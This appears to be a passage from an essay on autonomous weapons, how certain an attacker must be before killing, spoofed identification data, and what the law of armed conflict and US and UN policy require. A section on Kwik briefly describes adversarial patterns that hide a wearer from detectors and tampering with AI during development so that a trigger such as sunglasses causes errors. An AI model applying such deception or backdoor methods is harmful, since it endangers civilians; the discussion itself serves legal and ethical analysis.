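Devitt, a researcher in Australia, suggests using these theories to design and assess weapons that select targets themselves. She compares three designs.

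The first acts only on knowledge, which requires high competence in a narrow task. Devitt's example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles. It checks whether a contact is closing, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship and whether its speed is within set limits. Devitt considers this safe because only offensive weapons could meet the criteria. That may be too confident, since the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were also meant to describe weapons, and a British Tornado jet met them in 2003.

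Devitt's second design acts on rational belief that may fall short of knowledge. It assigns each proposition a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, revises that confidence as evidence arrives, and weighs the possible outcomes. Her example is a supply vehicle that plans a route around objects whose movements it can only predict.

The third design combines the first two. An armed drone would use degrees of confidence to navigate and to classify what its camera sees, but before using lethal force it would switch to the stricter standard of reflective knowledge. It would examine how it had reached its conclusion and seek appropriate human input. Devitt also says that a drone that normally relies on its camera, a human operator and outside intelligence may have to withdraw if it loses contact with the last two.

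The proposal usefully makes a machine's uncertainty visible and ties it to what the machine may do. But no machine can follow the instruction to fire only when it knows, because knowledge requires the belief to be true, and the machine can judge truth only from its evidence. The gunner in the field of copies would have passed his own check. In practice, the stricter standard has to mean higher confidence, more independent sources and a test of whether those sources are reliable in that place. Devitt offers as a demonstration the Tomahawk cruise missile, which compares the ground below with stored maps and corrects its course. That checks where the missile is, but not whether the people who chose the target identified it correctly.

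### Defeaters that a machine cannot represent

A system of this kind assigns confidence only to the propositions in its set. If "an enemy is falsifying this link" is not among them, signs of falsification will change its confidence in other propositions instead. Given falsified data, a system that allows only for friends, enemies and broken sensors might raise its confidence that more enemies have arrived.

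Designers can add a catch-all possibility, "none of the above", which gains probability when every listed explanation fits the data badly. This would catch clumsy deceptions but do little against false data that fits one of the listed explanations well. Devitt hopes that layered statistical models, in which general lessons constrain particular conclusions, could one day give machines something like reflective knowledge. Such a model might learn that sources can become unreliable, but it would still need a way to represent a source separately from its reports.

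Philosophers have a related dispute about people's beliefs. Scott Sturgeon argues that an undercutting defeater works only together with beliefs about the basis of one's own belief. On his view, the lamps matter to the visitor only because the visitor thinks the belief is based on how the widgets look. John Pollock's account doesn't require this. *Undercutting Defeat* sides largely with Pollock for beliefs inferred from other beliefs, and with Sturgeon for beliefs that are not. If the distinction carries over to machines, a program that infers "hostile" from "no IFF reply" could drop the conclusion when someone tells it that jamming is blocking replies. An image classifier that goes straight from pixels to "tank" has no separate premise to drop, so another part of the system would have to discount its output.

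A person can recognize a defeater (a reason to doubt an identification) on the machine's behalf, provided that the machine has a control for lowering its trust in a source. Without that control, a commander who learns of spoofing can only accept the machine's conclusions or switch it off.

Reliabilists would say that test records can justify the commander's belief. People can trust a thermometer that has always agreed with other thermometers without explaining how it works, and Devitt argues that they can test and trust software in the same way, even if they can't explain its individual decisions. She expects reviewers to demand far more competence from a machine than from a human, because hundreds or thousands of copies may repeat the same error.

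Credible news of spoofing is an undercutting defeater for a test record, because the record, though still true, may no longer apply to today's feed. A test record can also itself give reason for doubt. American exercises before 2003 repeatedly showed encrypted IFF performing poorly, so commanders who had seen those results already had reason to doubt that an aircraft that did not reply was hostile.

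### How much certainty killing requires

Someone who acts on a well-justified belief can still kill the wrong person. In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) imagines Allie, a demolition worker, hearing on the radio that a sniper is shooting at a crowd from the building she is about to destroy. Through a telescope she sees a man who seems to be aiming a rifle. She thinks there is a 1 percent chance that he is innocent, and blows up the building. He was holding a camera with a long lens. In a second version, the radio gives no location and Allie has no telescope. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the man is innocent, but kills him anyway.

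Both acts violate the man's right to life. Lazar argues that the second is a graver wrong even in light of all the facts, because it shows more disrespect for him and makes his safety depend more on luck. He illustrates the disrespect with what a choice reveals about someone's values. If a person accepts a probability p of killing an innocent in return for a certain gain B, then the value V they place on avoiding that killing satisfies

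V ≤ B ÷ p

If p is 1 percent, V could be as much as 100 times the gain, but if p is 80 percent, it can be no more than 1.25 times the gain. If an attack brings a gain only when the target is hostile, the limit becomes B × (1 − p) ÷ p. In the earlier example of disguised objects, a flagged object had a 51 percent chance of being harmless, so someone who knew this and fired would be valuing a harmless person's life at no more than 0.96 times the gain from hitting an enemy.

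The operators in that example did not know about the disguises and thought there was an 8 percent chance that the target was harmless, which puts the limit at 11.5 times the gain. Lazar uses the agent's own probability, so if they are successfully deceived, their mistaken shot is a lesser wrong than the same shot after a credible warning. This seems to favour people who never ask about spoofing. But Lazar requires the belief to be sincere and sane, and he allows that someone may also act wrongly by failing to learn what the evidence supports.

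He is less sure about shots that hit the right target by luck. If the dimly seen man really was the sniper, Allie did not violate his right to life, though the sniper might still object to the risk she took if she could have stopped him without it. The gunner who had not heard about decoys is in a better position than Allie because he had good reason to be confident.

One might set a fixed standard of certainty, such as the criminal courts' "beyond reasonable doubt". Lazar (2018) thinks this approach faces insurmountable obstacles and prefers to weigh probabilities against what is at stake. One difficulty is that risks add up: two attacks that each carry a 4 percent chance of killing an innocent person would both pass a 5 percent limit, but together they carry a chance of almost 8 percent. A fixed limit is still easier to teach, and a crew with one minute to decide can hardly weigh everything.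 Both methods need an estimate of how likely the identification is to be correct, which undetected spoofing can distort.

*The Suspected Combatant Problem* (2026), a conference paper, treats uncertain identification as normal in war. Too low a standard of certainty would lead to widespread unjustifiable killing, while too high a standard could stop an army with a just cause from fighting effectively. Uncertainty also varies between armed groups, objects and domains of warfare, so a single threshold is hard to defend. The paper criticises objections to military AI that take perfect identification as the baseline. This criticism is fair because human crews also misidentify targets, but a useful comparison would have to test people and machines against the same deceptions.

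Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other agents who can understand the value of human life. A machine can't understand this, so a soldier can't pass the permission to kill on to it, however accurate it is or however well it represents its own doubt. The paper leaves open whether this objection outweighs the benefits such weapons might bring.

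Devitt's third design might meet their objection if a person really makes the decision to attack. But it would not by itself make the identification more reliable, because that person may be relying on the same falsified feed as the machine.

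## What the law requires when the data may be false

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to check their targets and, in some cases of doubt, to hold fire. It sets no percentage for how certain they must be before killing, and philosophers disagree about how much certainty is needed. The main legal rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that more than 170 states have joined. The United States has signed it but not ratified it.

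### The attacker's duties

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The legal scholar Aurel Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that customary law contains the same duty, so it also binds states outside the treaty. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that "feasible" means practicable given the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. A headquarters with a day to prepare an attack must therefore do more to verify the target than a crew with a minute to decide.

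Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. A pilot who arrives over a supposed barracks and sees a school has to break off, even if headquarters has approved the target.

Article 50 also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52 has a narrower rule for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. In case of doubt, attackers must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action. This wording fits a school that might contain a command post. It fits spoofing less well, because spoofing often creates doubt about what an object is, such as whether a ship is a warship or a cargo ship, rather than how it is being used.

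The Protocol doesn't say how much doubt is enough to trigger the presumption of civilian status. Britain declared that, for people, the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information, and that it doesn't override the commander's duty to protect the troops. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* originally denied that customary law contains such a presumption. A revision in July 2023 told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The difference from Article 50 may matter when the evidence is mixed, because a commander with some information pointing to a military target could perhaps satisfy the American wording while still in doubt.

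### Judging the decision without hindsight

Courts judge an attacker's decision by what the attacker knew or should have known at the time. The classic case concerns Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They did not, and the destruction proved unnecessary. An American tribunal at Nuremberg still acquitted him on that charge because the danger had seemed real to him when he acted.

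But an attacker can't escape the duty to verify by not looking. Britain's declaration refers to information from all sources that is "reasonably available", which includes facts that an officer could have obtained by asking. Checking the shipping registry was enough to cast doubt on the Khat Shekan, the supposed Iranian tanker, and that information would be reasonably available to an officer with an hour and an internet connection.

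A commander who attacks civilians because of convincing false data has usually not committed a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks at civilians, and a genuine mistake about the target normally rules out that intent. The commander's state may still have broken Article 57 of Additional Protocol I if its forces skipped a check they could have made.

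### A cargo ship labelled as a corvette

Suppose a coastal missile battery receives a track over its network, labelled as an enemy corvette (a small warship). The object is really a cargo ship, and somebody has inserted the false identity. The battery's own radar confirms that a ship is there, and the battery has a drone that could reach it in 15 minutes.

The Protocol's detailed rules on attacks mostly concern harm to civilians on land. For combat at sea, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of naval law by experts, calls for all feasible measures to find out whether a target is a military objective. The battery's commander therefore has to check the ship much as they would check a target on land.

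A commander who has heard nothing about spoofing must still send the drone if there is time, because the law requires doing everything feasible to verify the target. If the drone is unavailable and the supposed corvette seems about to fire, the commander may have only the radar and the ship's recent movements to go on. Firing may then be lawful, even though everyone killed is a civilian.

To see what a warning changes, suppose that the label is normally wrong once in 200 times, but that in an area known to be affected by spoofing it is wrong once in five. The commander measures the ship's length by radar, a test that every corvette passes and one cargo ship in ten passes by chance. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the target is a cargo ship is then

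no warning: (0.005 × 0.1) ÷ (0.005 × 0.1 + 0.995) ≈ 1 in 2,000

known spoofing: (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 1 in 41.

The two commanders made the same check and got the same result, but the one who knows about the spoofing has far more reason for doubt. If the drone would also expose 99 percent of the remaining cargo ships, sending it would reduce that commander's risk to about 1 in 4,000. If a deceiver had deliberately picked a cargo ship of the right length, the radar test would be useless, and the risk after the drone's flight would be 1 in 401.

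If no further check is possible, a commander who knows about the spoofing has a much weaker case for firing. However, a standing warning about spoofing across a whole region can't make every attack there unlawful, because an enemy could then protect its fleet with one transmitter. The warning matters only if it concerns the evidence the commander is using. False satellite signals, for example, don't affect what a drone's camera shows of a ship's guns.

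The warning might also arrive after the missile has been launched. Article 57 requires the attack to be cancelled if it becomes "apparent" that the target is not military. News of spoofing is an undercutting defeater: it removes a reason for thinking that the target is military without showing that it isn't. On a literal reading, the commander could therefore let the missile continue. The better reading is probably that the duty to verify applies again while someone can still divert the missile, because the evidence that satisfied it no longer supports the identification.

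### Verification in stages

NATO doctrine divides target selection into steps. Staff find a candidate, describe it and work out its military function. They then check the accuracy and age of the intelligence, review whether an attack would be lawful, and rank the approved targets. Just before firing, the unit must establish that the object in front of it is the one on the list, which is called "positive identification". Urgent targets go through a shortened version of this process. Sari concludes that people and machines select targets by gradually narrowing down a pool of candidates.

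False data that enters early can go undetected through all the later steps. If staff listed the cargo ship as a corvette, the unit could positively identify the listed ship and still attack civilians, because the last step compares the ship with the list without rechecking whether it belongs there.

An autonomous weapon usually takes over near the end of the targeting process. The operator chooses a category of target, and the weapon finds members of it. The Israeli Harpy, for example, flies over a set area, compares the radar emissions it detects with a stored library of hostile ones, and attacks a match without human approval. Sari doubts that any weapon now in use could carry out the entire process, partly because judging the credibility of intelligence is hard to automate.

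Sari divides the duty to verify into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and picking out the actual person or object. An operator can do some of this in advance for a whole category, such as enemy air-defence radars, but nobody can pick out a particular radar before the weapon has found it. He therefore argues that the duty continues after launch. Weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage also has to wait, because it requires a verified military target.

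The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggests instead that the operator must finish verifying the target before launch, and holds that nobody may delegate legal assessments to a machine. One argument for its position is that the law binds people. If the duty to verify continues when no person can act on it, either the machine has to perform it or nobody does. The ICRC's view would limit such weapons to places where the operator can verify targets beforehand, such as a stretch of sea with no civilian ships.

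Spoofing is a problem on both views. A transmitter that imitated a radar in the Harpy's library would pass the comparison, which tests only whether the signal resembles the radar's, not whether it is genuine. The operator assessed reliability before launch, and the interference may have started since. Short flights over small areas reduce this risk, as does a link that lets the operator recall the weapon, unless the enemy jams the link.

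Similar problems arise with software that only recommends targets. According to reports cited by Sari, Israel's Habsora system confirms that a flagged phone is at a particular address before it alerts an analyst. This helps prevent errors, but an enemy who knew about the check could carry a flagged phone into somebody else's house.

### Ruses and perfidy

The law permits most of the deceptions described so far. Article 37 allows ruses of war and gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. Ukraine's wooden rocket launchers and Russia's foam drones both count as ruses.

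Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to believe that the law entitles them to protection, or obliges them to give it, while intending to betray that belief. For example, a soldier commits perfidy if he pretends to surrender and then shoots his captors.

A deception is perfidy only if the false belief it creates is about legal protection. A bomber that answers an IFF query with a stolen code makes a battery's crew think it is friendly, but friendly military aircraft have no protected status in the sense of Article 37. The HPCR Manual, a restatement of the law of air and missile warfare by a group of experts, therefore lists false military codes among lawful ruses, provided they are not distress signals or protected codes. It would be perfidy for the same bomber to broadcast an airliner's identity over ADS-B to get close and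 then kill the crew.

Naval custom is more permissive and allows a warship to sail under a false flag as long as it shows its own before attacking. But under the San Remo Manual, it may never pose as a hospital ship or as a passenger ship carrying civilians. A false merchant identity on AIS is a close equivalent of a false flag, though the manual was written before ships carried AIS.

The deceiver made the cargo ship, a protected object, look like a lawful target. This isn't perfidy, because perfidy involves feigning protection. But a ruse is lawful only if it breaks no other rule, and deliberately attacking civilians breaks several. The remaining question is whether the deceiver has attacked civilians.

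### Is redirecting a weapon an attack?

In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), Jonathan Kwik examines what the law requires when inputs are designed to make an enemy's AI fail. His shorter article, *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare*, shows a T-shirt whose pattern makes a detector miss the wearer. Other methods tamper with a system during its development so that a chosen trigger later causes an error. The trigger could be as ordinary as the sunglasses in the first paper's title.

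The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Putting on sunglasses is not violent, but it could cause an enemy's weapon to fire at a crowd. Kwik proposes to decide such cases by whether the harm was foreseeable. According to the Asser Institute's *Is wearing sunglasses an attack?*, foreseeability under his model determines both whether the input is an attack and whether responsibility stays with the weapon's user or passes to the deceiver.

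On this approach, hiding a tank from a detector would not normally be an attack, because the tank's crew wants the weapon to find nothing and can't tell what else it might hit. Making a crowded ferry look like a warship to a weapon that targets warships would be an attack, because deaths are the obvious result. The idea that violence can be indirect is not new. Few lawyers would hesitate to call opening a dam above a town an attack, even though it involves no weapon.

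The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* argues against extending this too far. If a defender deflects a weapon without directing it at another target, it is hard to call the deflection violent, and the violent actor is still the state that fired. The article concedes that many cases in between will be difficult. In the Gulf in 2026, for example, states probably used false satellite signals to divert Iranian drones. They could foresee that each drone would come down, but often not where. If the defenders knew the signals were steering drones towards a particular town, their claim to have only deflected them would be much weaker.

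Another objection is that a defender who redirects a weapon towards its own population is hardly using it "against the adversary", however foreseeable the deaths. Britain's false reports about the V-1s in 1944 would have raised this problem if the Protocol had existed. Article 58 offers some protection because it requires a state to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks.

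If responsibility passed entirely to the deceiver, armies would also have less reason to make their AI systems resistant to deception, since the enemy would bear the blame for the resulting deaths. But the law can hold both sides responsible, each for its own breach. For example, the deceiver may have attacked civilians, and the user may have failed to verify the target despite a warning.

### American policy on autonomous weapons

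The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to plan for enemy deception. Its definition of "failure" includes jamming, spoofing and decoys alongside software errors and human mistakes. Developers have to make AI in these weapons resilient against spoofing, and testers have to try the weapons against adversaries who adapt. If an enemy's likely countermeasures change substantially, a weapon that needed senior officials' approval may need it again.

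The directive is internal policy, though it also requires a legal review of each weapon. The department aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which the directive does not quantify. Some weapons are exempt from the senior approval, including supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks by targeting equipment such as missiles. An automatic air-defence battery seems to qualify for this exemption, even though Patriot's errors in 2003 occurred in a similar role. The deputy secretary can also waive the approval for urgent military need.

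A larger gap is that the directive does not cover systems that are not weapons. It would not apply to software that combined sensor reports and recommended the cargo ship as a target, even though the false identity would cause the error at that stage. Such software may become more important. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine in which AI is expected to initiate actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions.

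In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. In mid-August, before the deadline, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 edition.

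Just Security's article points out that the directive doesn't make clear whether drones may hunt for individual tanks if an operator approves an attack on a "particular formation of enemy tanks" and the formation scatters before the drones arrive. The update could address this. Decoys would make the problem worse, because a drone searching for a tank could find a decoy instead, and the operator's approval would be no evidence that the decoy was part of the formation.

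### The UN talks

A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and booby-traps. In 2019, the treaty's members endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, countries developing or acquiring such weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing. The principles are not binding, and a country could follow this one without adopting any safeguards.

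States still disagree about how much control people must keep. In September 2025, 42 of them advocated "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the group, according to The Cove. NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which gives armed forces more discretion. Neither phrase specifies what a person in control must know about the data's reliability.

The group's task was to prepare elements of a possible agreement for the convention's Review Conference in November 2026. Its draft of 5 June 2026, which Sari quotes, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. A weapon can meet this description even if it does these things unreliably.

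The draft excludes systems for which personnel determine the specific target or group of targets. This makes sense as a definition of autonomy, but it leaves out a missile that an officer fires at a particular ship because a screen shows a false identity for it. The main safeguard for that attack is still the duty to verify under Article 57 and its customary equivalent.
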